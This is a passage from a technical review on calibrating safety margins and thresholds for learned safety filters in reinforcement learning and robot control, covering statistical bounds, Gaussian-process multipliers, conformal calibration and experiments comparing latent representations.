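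*Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) uses Cantelli's inequality to set the margin in a reinforcement learning system. In the main test, a simulated agent has to cross a slippery bridge on a grid of 400 squares, where 4% of moves go in a random wrong direction. From counts of where earlier moves led, the agent estimates the mean and variance of the risk of entering an unsafe square within two steps. Because higher risk is worse, it adds standard deviations to the mean instead of subtracting them. For a required confidence C, it adds √(C / (1 − C)) standard deviations, which is 2 for 80%, 3 for 90% and 9.9 for 99%. The agent may take only actions whose risk, with this margin added, is below a set limit. If no action qualifies, it takes the one with the lowest mean risk.

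The mean and variance are approximations, so the guarantee is approximate too. Mitta and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true values if every reachable state is visited infinitely often, but the margin matters most on the first few visits. They also lower C as visits accumulate, which shrinks the multiplier towards 0.

On average over ten runs, an ordinary learning agent whose only safeguard was a penalty for failure entered unsafe squares in 990.5 of 1,500 episodes. An agent with the margin, a risk limit of 1% and a mild initial belief that moves usually go where intended did so in 0.5 of 500. An agent with the same limit but no initial belief failed in 28% of its episodes, and loosening its limit to 33% cut the failure rate to 11%. Under the strict limit, every action near a hazard looked too risky, so the agent relied on the lowest-mean rule, whose estimates came from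 almost no data. In one run it kept choosing to stay put near a hazard until it slipped. A larger margin can therefore cause failures when it rules out every action and the fallback is poor. These experiments varied the initial beliefs and risk limits, so they don't show how much Cantelli's multiplier itself contributed.

### From one state to many

An agent that began with accurate beliefs about the bridge failed in 14.4 of 500 episodes under the 1% limit, far more often than the one with vaguer beliefs. It correctly estimated that standing next to a hazard carried about a 1% risk per step, and it regularly walked there, so the risk accumulated over many steps.

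The lower bound can be wrong at any check, so the chance of at least one error grows with the number of checks. With k = 3 and normal errors, the true score has a 0.135% chance of falling below the bound at each check. Over 1,000 independent checks, the chance that this happens at least once is 1 − 0.99865¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 74%. A car that checks its state 20 times a second makes 1,000 checks in 50 seconds.

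The true figure for a real car is probably lower, because consecutive states are similar and their errors tend to be correlated. If all 1,000 errors were identical, the chance would still be 0.135%. A violation is also not always a missed hazard, since the true score can be below the bound but above the threshold.

The more actions a planner searches through, the more likely it is to find an unsafe one that the filter labels safe. Suppose it proposes 1,000 actions whose true scores are all just below the threshold, and the errors in their estimated scores are independent. There is a 74% chance that the filter labels at least one of them safe and lets it through.

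A simple remedy is to divide the tolerable chance of error by the number of states, which works even when the errors are related. To keep the total chance at 1% over 1,000 states, each state gets 0.001%. If the errors are normal, this requires k = 4.3, and a million states require only k = 5.6. Under Cantelli's inequality, the multipliers are 316 and 10,000. Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, found the same contrast for measurement noise. When they knew only the variance of the noise, the multiplier grew with the square root of the number of points to cover, so they suggest accepting a separate guarantee for each state instead. However, k = 5.6 is reliable only if the errors still follow a normal distribution at probabilities of one in 100 million, which no realistic test could check.

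Some engineers choose the weaker guarantee. In *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems*, Wei, Yi and colleagues (2024) tuned controllers with up to thousands of settings. They took k from the normal distribution so that each trial would be safe with a chosen probability. At 95%, five trials in every hundred could be unsafe. They accepted this risk because stricter methods can stall. In a test with 1,000 settings, SafeOpt, a widely used method that tries only combinations of settings its lower bound labels safe, never got beyond its starting points.

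### When the standard deviation comes from five networks

The normal figures also require an exact σ, but an ensemble of five networks gives only a rough estimate. The five predictions will sometimes be close together by chance, which makes the margin too small even though the mean may be wrong.

Student's t-distribution accounts for this. Suppose the members' scores and the true score are independent draws from the same normal distribution, and the members' average is exactly at its centre. For the same 0.135% tail, the multiplier is then about 19 with three members, 6.6 with five, 4.1 with ten and 3.5 with twenty, instead of 3. An engineer who keeps k = 3 with five members has a tail of about 2%, close to what k = 2 gives when σ is exact.

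The average of five scores differs slightly from the true centre, which raises the multiplier by a further factor of √(1 + 1/5), from 6.6 to about 7.3. These multipliers assume that the software calculates the standard deviation by dividing the sum of squared deviations by 4, one less than the number of members. Some libraries divide by 5 by default, which makes σ about 11% too small.

The correction adds false alarms mainly where the members disagree somewhat. A state with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 is still labelled safe, because its bound falls only from 0.7 to 0.34. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the bound falls from 0.4 to −0.32 and the label changes to unsafe.

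No correction of this kind helps when all the ensemble members make the same mistake. At the car's second obstacle, the five networks gave similar scores that were all far too high. The t-distribution does not apply there because it assumes that the true score is another draw from the same distribution as the networks' scores, and the true score was far from theirs.

### Multipliers that hold everywhere at once

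For a Gaussian process, a multiplier can cover every state at once without counting the states. The true function is fixed but unknown, and only the measurement noise is random. The engineer picks a small probability δ, and the bound must hold at every state and after every new measurement with probability at least 1 − δ. A valid multiplier, which papers usually write as β, has two parts:

**k = function norm bound + noise term**

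The norm measures how large and how sharply varying a function is, relative to the chosen kernel. With a squared-exponential kernel, a prior mean of 0 and a prior standard deviation of 1, a function that falls from 1 to −1 over one kernel length ℓ has a norm of at least 2.3. If it falls that far over a tenth of ℓ, the norm is at least 20. A function that jumps has no finite norm. This is a problem for safety functions, which often change sharply at the edge of danger, and which do jump if they are built from labels of +1 for safe and −1 for failed.

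The engineer must choose a number B at least as large as the true norm. When the measurements have no noise, σ(x) is the largest error that any function of norm 1 could have at x. Subtracting B·σ(x) therefore covers every function with a norm up to B, at every state, but it also causes more false alarms. With a single observation of 1 and ℓ = 1, the rule with k = 2 labelled states safe up to 0.47 from the observation. With B = 10, that distance shrinks to 0.10.

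The noise term allows for noisy measurements bending the mean away from the truth. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, recommend a version that software can compute directly from the data, based on a 2013 thesis by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori:

**noise term = (R / τ) · √( ln det(I + K/τ²) + 2 ln(1/δ) )**

K and τ² are the kernel matrix and noise variance from the Gaussian process formulas. The noise must have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. The determinant grows as the measured states become more varied. If R and τ are both 0.1, δ is 1% and the prior standard deviation is 1, then 20 measurements at the same state give a noise term of 4.1. If the measurements are at states far apart, the noise term is 10.1, because noise can then distort the mean in more places. Adding B = 10 to this larger term gives k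 = 20.1, several times the usual 2 or 3.

Teutsch and colleagues reduce this waste by separating the two sources of error. The standard bound multiplies σ by the noise term everywhere, even far from the data, where there are no measurements for noise to distort. Their bound makes the noise part small there, which leaves a margin of roughly B times the prior standard deviation. With the numbers above, the multiplier in unfamiliar states would drop from 20.1 to about 10. In a simulated control task with one state variable, the controller could find a provably safe action in the fewest states when it used the standard bound. It could do so in more states with their bound, whose advantage over an older alternative grew with more data. All of these bounds still require the right kernel and a correct B.

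### What happened when engineers used a constant

Fiedler and colleagues report that every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants they knew of had replaced the valid multiplier with something simpler. Published systems, including some that tuned flying robots, used constants of 2, 3 or 4. The review *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) notes similar shortcuts in predictive control. The valid formulas were often too cautious to use or difficult to compute.

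Fiedler and colleagues first tested whether the true function stays within two standard deviations of the mean. They generated 100 random functions on the range −2 to 2, each with a norm of 10. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements at inputs between 0 and 1, and fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel. On average, the function was more than two standard deviations from the mean at some point in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets.

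Some violations were to be expected, because a band of two standard deviations covers each state only about 95% of the time even when the model is right, and this test checked the whole range. The variation between functions is more informative. The standard deviation was 3,882, larger than the average, so some functions almost never left the band and others left it very often. This is probably because the data covered only a quarter of the range. Where there are no data, the band always runs from about −2 to 2, so a function that leaves it there will leave it in every data set. The 95% is an average over functions that are likely under the Gaussian process, so it may not hold for the one function an engineer has.

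They then ran SafeOpt itself to see whether such violations led to unsafe trials. The algorithm had 20 trials to find the best setting of a function while staying above a safety threshold, starting from settings known to be safe. It also had a correct limit on the function's slope, so k was not its only protection. On the worst of the 100 functions, 2,862 of 10,000 runs with k = 2 (28.62%) included at least one unsafe trial. The average across the functions was 3.95%, so an engineer who tested k = 2 on a few typical ones could easily miss the problem.

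They repeated the test with the valid multiplier and different values of B, with the true norm set to 10. Performance is how far the chosen setting's score rose above the threshold, as a share of the best possible rise.

| Rule | Runs that never started exploring | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Valid formula, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
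| Valid formula, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Valid formula, B = 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| Known limit on slope | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

With the correct B, there were no unsafe runs in a million, but almost a third of the runs never tried anything new. Doubling B raised that share to more than two thirds, and setting B too low led to missed hazards again. The valid formula therefore works well only if B is chosen well, and Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers currently have no way to work out B from what they know about a machine. The known mathematical descriptions of the norm mostly give lower limits, but guaranteeing safety requires an upper limit. Picking a very large B doesn't solve this, because nobody knows what counts as large.

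A wrong kernel also breaks the guarantee. When the kernel's length scale was four times too long, unsafe trials returned even with the correct norm. Fiedler and colleagues report a rate of 12.57% over all runs and 9.43% (943 in 10,000) for the worst function. These figures can't both be right, because an average can't exceed the worst case, but both are far above the 1% allowed by the formula.

### Estimating the norm from data

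In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) try to estimate B instead of guessing it. Their software generates 1,000 random functions that agree with the measurements so far, computes their norms and uses a value near the highest as its estimate. As measurements accumulate, the random functions come to resemble the true one and the estimate tightens. In a test on 200 functions with known norms, the estimate was too low for two.

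On a function with a norm of 5, SafeOpt made unsafe trials when B was 1 and did not find the best setting in the time allowed when B was 25. The version that estimated B stayed safe and found the best setting. It also tuned the balancing controller of a real pendulum in 30 trials, none of them unsafe.

The method assumes that the true function comes from the same distribution as the random ones, which Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge nobody can confirm in practice. Even under that assumption, their formal guarantee holds with a probability of only about 89% at the settings they used, because B is high enough with probability 90% and the bound then holds with probability 99%. They also note that norms tend to be largest in unsafe regions, for example where a small change of setting makes a stable controller unstable. Safe measurements provide little information about those regions, so Tokmak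 and colleagues estimate separate norms for small areas around each measurement.

### Limiting how fast the score can change

Fiedler and colleagues propose a different remedy, which decides what is safe without using the standard deviation. The engineer supplies a limit L on how fast the score can change with distance, known as a Lipschitz constant, and a limit E on the size of the measurement noise. If a state has a measured score y, then a state at distance d from it gets the safe label when:

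**y − E − L·d ≥ h**

If both limits are correct, the label is never wrong. The Gaussian process then only determines what to try next, so the engineer can tune k without affecting safety.

Suppose the car is 1 m from the obstacle's centre, where its score is 0.75, and E is 0.05. Between the obstacle and a distance of 1.5 m, the score changes by at most 3 per metre. With L = 3, everything within (0.75 − 0.05) / 3 = 0.23 m of the car is labelled safe. This is correct, because the obstacle's edge is 0.5 m away. The second obstacle, 2 m further out, is well outside this distance and stays labelled unsafe. If the engineer had guessed L = 1, the safe distance would have been 0.7 m, which includes part of the first obstacle.

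In the experiments, this method had no unsafe runs and performed better than SafeOpt even when SafeOpt had the correct norm. But Fiedler and colleagues computed L from the true function and added 10%, which no engineer can do with an unknown machine. The comparison in which SafeOpt had the correct norm therefore tested neither method with a realistic guess. Tokmak and colleagues object that L is about as hard to estimate as the norm. Measuring L on the machine also requires trials, which have to be safe before L is known.

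L has the advantage that engineers can reason about it. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest taking it from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation, and say practitioners have to judge it case by case. For example, a braking distance can change only so much for each extra km/h. The method suits scores that change gradually and that a sensor can measure directly, but not a classifier trained on camera images with labels of +1 and −1, because those labels jump at the edge of failure and have no finite L.

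The noise limit E also affects false alarms. If E equals the largest possible noise, a safe setting can still return a measurement below the threshold and trigger an emergency stop. Fiedler and colleagues doubled E in their experiments to prevent this, which left fewer settings labelled safe.

### A procedure for choosing k

1. **Set the tolerable chance of a missed hazard** from the costs of a miss and a false alarm, including what the fallback controller costs when it takes over.
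2. **Decide what that chance covers.** It can apply to each check, a whole drive or every state at once. For a fixed number of checks, divide the chance by that number.
3. **Choose an assumption about the errors and calculate k.** Use the t-distribution if the standard deviation comes from a small ensemble. For a Gaussian process that must be right everywhere, use the valid formula and repeat it with B halved and doubled.
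4. **Check that states far from the data still come out unsafe**, using the prior mean and prior standard deviation for a Gaussian process and left-out states for other methods.
5. **Count the false alarms.** If the filter refuses nearly everything, the engineer needs more data, a better estimate of uncertainty or a weaker guarantee, and should say which one they chose.

Suppose the car makes 20 checks a second for ten minutes, or 12,000 checks in all. The table gives the k needed for a 1% chance of a violation, either at each check or over the whole drive.

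| What the engineer assumes | k for 1% at each check | k for 1% over the drive |
|---|---|---|
| Normal errors, exact standard deviation | 2.3 | 4.8 |
| Normal errors, standard deviation from five networks | 3.7 | 44 |
| Only that the mean and variance are correct | 9.9 | 1,095 |

A multiplier of 44 would label almost everything unsafe, so this method cannot provide a guarantee for the whole drive with only five networks. The engineer can train more networks, or set the margin from errors on held-out data, which does not require the errors to be normally distributed.

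A constant such as 3 can be a reasonable starting point. Fiedler and colleagues accept that constants have worked in practice, but say they produce cautious behaviour, not a guarantee. A report on the filter should make clear which of these it is describing. For the car, it might read: "We set k = 3 and calculated the standard deviation from the scores of five networks. If the scores are normally distributed and the true score is like another draw from the same distribution, the true score is below the bound in 2 to 3% of checks. We make no claim about a whole drive, or about places where all five networks may be wrong in the same way."

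## Calibrating the threshold and measuring false alarms against missed hazards

An engineer who knows the true outcomes for a set of states not used in training can choose k by measurement instead of relying on assumptions about the errors. The engineer can label those states using different values of k and count the false alarms and missed hazards each value causes.

### How k trades false alarms for missed hazards

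The lower-bound label accepts a state when μ − k·σ ≥ h. Rearranging gives an equivalent rule:

**label x "safe" if (μ(x) − h) / σ(x) ≥ k**

The left side is the number of standard deviations by which the mean exceeds the threshold. In the running example, this ratio is 10 for the familiar clear state, −5 for the state about to hit the obstacle and 1.7 for the unfamiliar state. The unfamiliar state is labelled safe at k = 1.5 and unsafe at k = 2. Raising k can only turn "safe" labels into "unsafe" ones, so false alarms cannot fall and missed hazards cannot rise.

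Plotting the two error rates for every k gives a trade-off curve. The usual version, an ROC curve, plots the share of hazards caught against the share of safe states refused. The table shows five points on an invented curve, where the ratio is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 and a mean of 4 for safe states and 0 for hazards.

| k | Safe states refused | Hazards missed |
|---|---|---|
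| 0 | 0.4% | 50% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 25% |
| 2 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 25% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 50% | 0.4% |

Moving the threshold h while k stays fixed also traces a curve, which can differ from the one traced by moving k. Suppose state A has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and state B has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Raising k from 3 with h at 0 rejects B first, at k = 6. Raising h from 0 with k at 3 rejects A first, at h = 0.7. Plotting both curves is worthwhile because one may give fewer false alarms for the same number of misses.

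A single accuracy figure hides the trade-off between false alarms and missed hazards. Provost and Fawcett point out in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* that if 999 cases in 1,000 are ordinary, a rule that calls everything ordinary is 99.9% accurate. A filter that labelled every state safe would score the same on data with one hazard per 1,000 states.

### Choosing a point from costs and base rates

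The best point on the curve depends on the costs of the two mistakes and on the base rate p, which is the share of proposed actions that are hazards. Provost and Fawcett give the expected cost per action as:

**p × (miss rate) × (cost of a miss) + (1 − p) × (false-alarm rate) × (cost of a false alarm)**

Raising k is worthwhile as long as each extra percentage point of false alarms removes more than this many percentage points of misses:

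**(1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm) / (p × (cost of a miss))**

In the worked example, ordinary cases outnumber hazards five to one. If a miss is 25 times as bad as a false alarm, the formula gives 5/25, so each percentage point added to the false-alarm rate has to lower the miss rate by at least 0.2 points. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it has to lower the miss rate by at least 5 points. On the invented curve, the best k is 2.9 in the first case and 1.1 in the second.

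The best k depends on the base rate, p, as much as on how bad each kind of error is. If one action in 1,000 is a hazard and a miss is still 25 times as bad as a false alarm, the best k on the same curve is about 0. Engineers often add hazards to their test data to have enough to count. They can still estimate the two error rates from that data, but they have to estimate p from the conditions in which the car will drive.

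The formula also assumes that a correct refusal carries no penalty, which was false for the car on the motorway. There, the penalty was 99 for a miss and 60 for stopping for a real hazard, so a correct refusal reduced the penalty by only 39, while a false alarm added 50. With one hazard in six actions, the best k falls from 2.9 to about 1.0.

When two filters' curves cross, the better filter depends on the base rate and on how heavily false alarms and missed hazards are weighted. Provost and Fawcett draw the convex hull of all the curves, which is the tightest boundary around them that never bends inward. A filter whose curve never touches this boundary is not the best choice under any weighting, so the engineer can discard it before knowing the weights.

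### Conformal calibration, step by step

A k that misses 2% of the hazards in a sample may miss more of the next ones, because the engineer chose it to suit that sample. Conformal calibration allows for this by using ranks. It works with any model and any shape of error distribution. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a version that calibrates the multiplier on a standard deviation. They bound errors in both directions, but a safety margin only has to cover scores that are too high, so the steps become:

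1. Collect n held-out states whose true scores are known.
2. For each one, calculate (μ − true score) / σ, the number of standard deviations by which the mean is too high.
3. Sort these n numbers from smallest to largest.
4. Choose a tolerable error rate α, and set k to the number in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 states and α = 5%, k is the 95th smallest number. When the number for a new state joins the list, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, and only five of those are above the 95th. The true score of a new state therefore falls below the lower bound at most 5% of the time. This guarantee holds even if the standard deviation is poorly estimated. For example, if every σ is half as large as it should be, k comes out twice as large.

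"Equally likely" assumes that the calibration states and the new state are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. States drawn independently under the same conditions are exchangeable, but they are not if all the calibration states come from dry floors and the new one comes from an icy floor.

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, took only one vehicle's path from each recorded driving scene because consecutive moments of one drive are so similar. They note that each new moment can still be exchangeable with the resulting set even when the new moments resemble each other. The average error rate then holds, but the errors may cluster. Clustered errors matter little to a driver who rarely meets a hazard, but more to a company whose whole fleet could fail on the same day.

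The 5% is also an average over all states. If one state in twenty is a hazard, the bound could fail at every hazard and still hold for 95% of states. To limit missed hazards, the engineer has to calibrate on hazards alone.

### Calibrating on hazards

Luo and colleagues calibrate the threshold this way for warning systems. The engineer collects held-out hazards, scores each one and sets a cut-off that only a few exceed. With 99 hazards and a tolerable miss rate of 5%, the filter accepts a new action only if it scores higher than the fifth-highest hazard. A new hazard has a 5 in 100 chance of being accepted. The cut-off is a value of k if the score is the ratio (μ − h) / σ, and a value of h if the score is the lower bound itself.

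The method needs at least 1/ε − 1 hazards for a miss rate of ε, which is 19 for 5%, 49 for 2% and 499 for 0.2%. With fewer, the filter must refuse every action, or at least a random share of them. Luo and colleagues prove that with T hazards, any such rule based only on ranks refuses at least 1 − (T + 1)ε of safe actions. With 24 hazards and a 2% target, it refuses at least half of them.

Even when the calibration set meets the minimum, the 5% is only an average over all the sets the engineer might have collected, and the miss rate from the actual set varies around it. Angelopoulos and Bates give the exact distribution of that rate, and *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) emphasises how wide it becomes when the set is small. With 99 independent hazards and a 5% target, the true miss rate lies between 2% and 9% in nine cases out of ten. To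 be 90% confident that the miss rate is below 5%, the engineer needs at least 45 hazards and a cut-off above all of them.

Luo and colleagues tested their method on recorded driving and on a simulated robot gripper. With 50 to 70 hazards from one driving data set, misses stayed within the bound and false alarms were well below 1%. For the gripper, where a hazard was a failed grasp, the false-alarm rate was 11% at a 5% miss rate and 4% at a 10% miss rate. When they replaced the gripper's score with random numbers, misses still stayed within the bound, but the system raised false alarms on 90% to 95% of good grasps. Judging whether a filter is useful therefore requires its false-alarm rate as well as a bound on its misses.

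Safe examples can reduce those false alarms. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a warning system for a small drone, calibrated on 25 unsafe flights. Adding safe flights to the calculation reduced false alarms while keeping the same bound on misses.

The cut-off depends only on the hazards, so the bound on misses still holds if hazards become more or less common, as long as the kinds of hazard stay the same. The point on the curve with the lowest loss changes, however, because the loss formula contains p.

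### Two guarantees that are easy to confuse

Engineers also calibrate on familiar data. They measure uncertainty on clean held-out examples and flag any input that is more uncertain than nearly all of them, which Angelopoulos and Bates describe as outlier detection. Seo and colleagues set their filter's uncertainty cut-off this way because they had no labelled examples of unfamiliar transitions. The procedure is almost the same as calibrating on hazards, but it limits the rate of false alarms instead of missed hazards.

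| Calibration data | What the guarantee bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar states | False alarms on familiar states | Missed hazards, and false alarms on unfamiliar states |
| Held-out hazards | Misses of hazards like those | False alarms, and misses of new kinds of hazard |

Suppose the small car has 99 familiar states, and the 95th smallest standard deviation among them is 0.2. With 0.2 as the cut-off, at most 5% of new familiar states trigger a false alarm. But the five networks' scores for the car's second obstacle had a standard deviation of only 0.16, so the filter would accept that obstacle. The guarantee would still hold, because it only limits false alarms on familiar states.

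Calibrating on hazards would not help either if all 99 hazards were approaches to the first obstacle. The argument from ranks holds only if the new hazard is exchangeable with the old ones, and a hazard of a new kind is not. Engineers cannot calibrate on a new kind because they have no samples of it. They can leave one known kind out of both training and calibration and count how often the filter misses it. This test is useful, but it does not bound the miss rate for a new kind.

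Weighting helps only with known changes. If the ratio of night to day driving will be three times as high in use as in the calibration data, Angelopoulos and Bates show how to give night states three times the weight of day states. This works if the relationship between states and outcomes stays the same. The rarer a new state was under the calibration conditions, the more weight it gets, and when that weight is large enough, the formula returns an infinite margin. The rule then labels the state unsafe, as it would if the engineer had no calibration data.

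A threshold set using familiar data may also cause many false alarms elsewhere. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) criticises Seo and colleagues' filter for this, since it can keep a robot out of places that are new but harmless. The paper's own method adjusts the threshold during operation.

In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) bound the unsafe share of what a filter accepts, which can be much higher than the miss rate. Suppose 1,000 actions include 500 hazards, and a filter misses 2% of the hazards and refuses 80% of the safe actions. It accepts 10 hazards and 100 safe actions, so 9% of what it accepts is unsafe. They use the bound to select recorded runs for training a robot, based on 200 yes-or-no safety judgements per task. With a limit of 25% unsafe runs and 90% confidence, they could certify a selection on four of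 15 tasks, and their procedure reports when it cannot certify one.

### Three triggers with equal performance on familiar data

An early experiment with streamed video shows that calibration on familiar data determines little about how a system behaves on other data. *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) studied Pensieve, a learned controller that picks the picture quality for each few seconds of video. The fallback was a simple rule based on how much video the player had already stored. As in robotics, the system has to decide when to switch from the learned controller to the fallback, though a mistake here freezes the picture instead of damaging a robot.

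They compared three triggers for handing over to the fallback:

- **Novelty detection** draws a boundary around the training data and checks whether recent network speeds lie outside it.
- **An agent ensemble** measures how much five separately trained controllers disagree about the next action.
- **A value ensemble** measures how much five networks disagree about how well Pensieve will do from the current state.

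Rotman and colleagues set the cut-offs so that all three gave the same video quality on networks like those in training. That quality was between the fallback's and Pensieve's, so unnecessary handovers lowered quality. They then tested 30 mismatched pairs of training and test data, taken from two real and four synthetic sets of network speeds. They rescaled the results so that 0 meant choosing at random and 1 meant using the fallback throughout.

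Pensieve alone usually scored below 1 and sometimes below 0. All three triggers improved its worst, average and median scores, but the agent ensemble's average was still worse than choosing at random. Novelty detection had the highest average and worst-case scores, while the value ensemble had the best single result.

Rotman and colleagues suspect that separately trained controllers learn different but equally good ways of acting, so they disagree even on familiar networks. Matching the other triggers on familiar networks then requires a cut-off that allows more disagreement, and the trigger fails to fire on unfamiliar ones. The value ensemble avoids this problem because its members all evaluate the same controller. An ensemble that scores safety is closer to the value ensemble, so it may not share the poor result of the ensemble of controllers.

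Novelty detection may have had an easy task, since its input was a short list of averages and standard deviations of network speed. Camera images would be harder. The triggers also required several alarms in a row before handing over, which prevents some false alarms but delays the response. At 20 checks per second, the small car would move 15 cm closer to an obstacle during three checks.

### Three representations at the same miss rate

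Conversely, Mootz and colleagues calibrated three filters to miss the same share of hazards and then counted their false alarms. Each filter judged actions from a different latent (compressed) representation.

In their simulated task, a planner uses a world model to steer a ball through a U-shaped maze. Each episode places one block at random in one of the maze's seven open cells. The filter receives two consecutive camera images and the ball's position and velocity, so it can detect the block only from the images. Each action consists of five pushes. The filter checks one action at a time, and if it refuses an action, the ball brakes. An action counts as a hazard when it makes the ball hit the block or a wall, either before the fifth push ends or as the ball then brakes to a stop. In 3,000 episodes of random actions, 16.8% of the actions were hazards.

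The designs differ in where the safety labels enter:

- **The planner's latent.** The world model trains without safety labels, and a classifier then learns to judge actions from its latent.
- **A jointly trained latent.** The world model also learns to predict the safety labels, and the planner and filter can share the resulting latent.
- **A separate safety latent.** The world model stays unchanged, and a second network, trained only on the safety labels, produces a small latent for the filter.

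Mootz and colleagues first measured how well each latent separates safe actions from hazards. They grouped similar latents into 100 clusters and similar actions into nine bins, which gives 900 cells. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard. If cell j holds aⱼ safe actions and bⱼ hazards, then:

**overlap = (sum of aⱼ over cells with bⱼ ≥ 1) / (sum of aⱼ over all cells)**

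They prove that a filter with one decision per cell must refuse at least this share of the safe actions if it accepts none of the recorded hazards. It must refuse every cell that contains a hazard, including the safe actions in that cell, and a filter that refuses only those cells reaches the minimum. For example, suppose three cells hold 50, 30 and 20 safe actions and 0, 1 and 9 hazards, respectively. The filter must refuse the second and third cells, which hold 50 of the 100 safe actions, so the overlap is 50%.

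A single hazard marks a whole cell as unsafe, so the overlap depends heavily on cell size. With 200 clusters instead of 100, the overlap fell from 96–97% to 84–86% for the planner's latent and from 44–46% to 37% for the safety latent. The ranking of the latents is more informative than the percentages, because a trained classifier can make different decisions within a cell.

To build the filters, they trained the same type of small classifier on each latent. They used one hazard from each of 598 calibration episodes to set the cut-off for a 2% miss rate. The last row of the table comes from a separate test, in which the planner ran with each filter.

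| | Planner's latent | Jointly trained latent | Separate safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The three miss rates are within sampling error of 2%. In 1,000 actions with 168 hazards, each filter would miss about 3 of them. Of the 832 safe actions, the filter on the planner's latent would refuse about 251 and the one on the safety latent about 134. Chance variation between calibration draws does not explain this gap, since over 200 draws the middle 80% of refusal rates ran from 26% to 34% for the planner's latent and from 14% to 18% for the safety latent.

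The filter on the planner's latent accepted 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused, but it still met the overall bound because it missed few of the wall hazards. To find out why it missed block hazards, Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was a hazard in one scene and safe in the other. The filter on the planner's latent gave both scenes the same label in every pair, because the latent had lost the block that was visible in the images. The filter on the safety latent labelled both scenes correctly in 86% of pairs, and the one on the jointly trained latent did so in 10%.

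An engineer who needs a bound for block hazards can calibrate on them separately and apply the stricter of the two cut-offs. A 2% limit requires at least 49 block hazards for calibration. With the planner's latent, the stricter cut-off would cause many more false alarms, because the filter could catch the remaining block hazards only by also refusing safe actions that look identical to them.

### Moving along the curve and moving the curve

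Mootz and colleagues repeated the calibration at seven miss rates, which traces each filter's trade-off curve. The table gives the share of safe actions refused.

| Target miss rate | Planner's latent | Jointly trained latent | Separate safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 66.8% | 64.3% | 28.0% |
| 0.5% | 55.5% | 54.3% | 24.7% |
| 1% | 40.2% | 42.7% | 20.5% |
| 2% | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| 5% | 19.5% | 19.6% | 11.4% |
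| 10% | 10.5% | 10.9% | 7.2% |
| 20% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 4.4% |

Changing k or the cut-off moves a filter up or down its own column, trading missed hazards against refused safe actions. At a 2% miss rate, the filter on the safety latent misses 3 hazards per 1,000 actions. To refuse as few safe actions, the filter on the planner's latent would have to miss between 5% and 10% of hazards, or 8 to 17 per 1,000 actions. Switching to the safety latent improves the whole trade-off curve, with the largest gain at low miss rates.

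A better trade-off curve can reduce both misses and false alarms. If a miss counts 25 times as much as a false alarm, the best of the seven levels for the planner's latent is 2%, with a weighted total of about 335 per 1,000 actions. For the safety latent, the best level is 1%, with a weighted total of about 213. Switching to the safety latent at these levels would halve the misses and cut false alarms from 251 to 171 per 1,000 actions.

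More information did not by itself make a representation better here. The same type of classifier refused 25.9% of safe actions at the 2% level when given the simulator's full state, including the block's exact position, compared with 16.1% when given the safety latent. Training on safety labels had apparently put the information into a form that a small classifier could use. Mootz and colleagues therefore say that their figures compare the classifiers they trained and are not the best possible on each latent.

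Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of the goals that the block did not cut off, but 48% of all episodes ended in contact with a wall or the block. With the safety latent's filter, it still reached 72% of those goals, and contacts fell to about 7% of episodes. The filters on the planner's latent and the jointly trained latent reduced contacts further, to about 4% and 1%, but stopped the planner short of the goal in 61% and 68% of the episodes with a reachable goal. The best choice again depends on how bad a contact is compared with a missed goal. The 2% bound did not formally apply in this test, because the calibration hazards came from random actions and the planner chooses its actions differently. All the results come from one maze and one world model.

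*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) reports a similar difference on a real robot arm. The arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and a spill counted as a hazard. One filter used only a camera, and the other also used a touch sensor on the gripper. Both filters' cut-offs were calibrated on 50 recorded spills, with a target miss rate of 12%.

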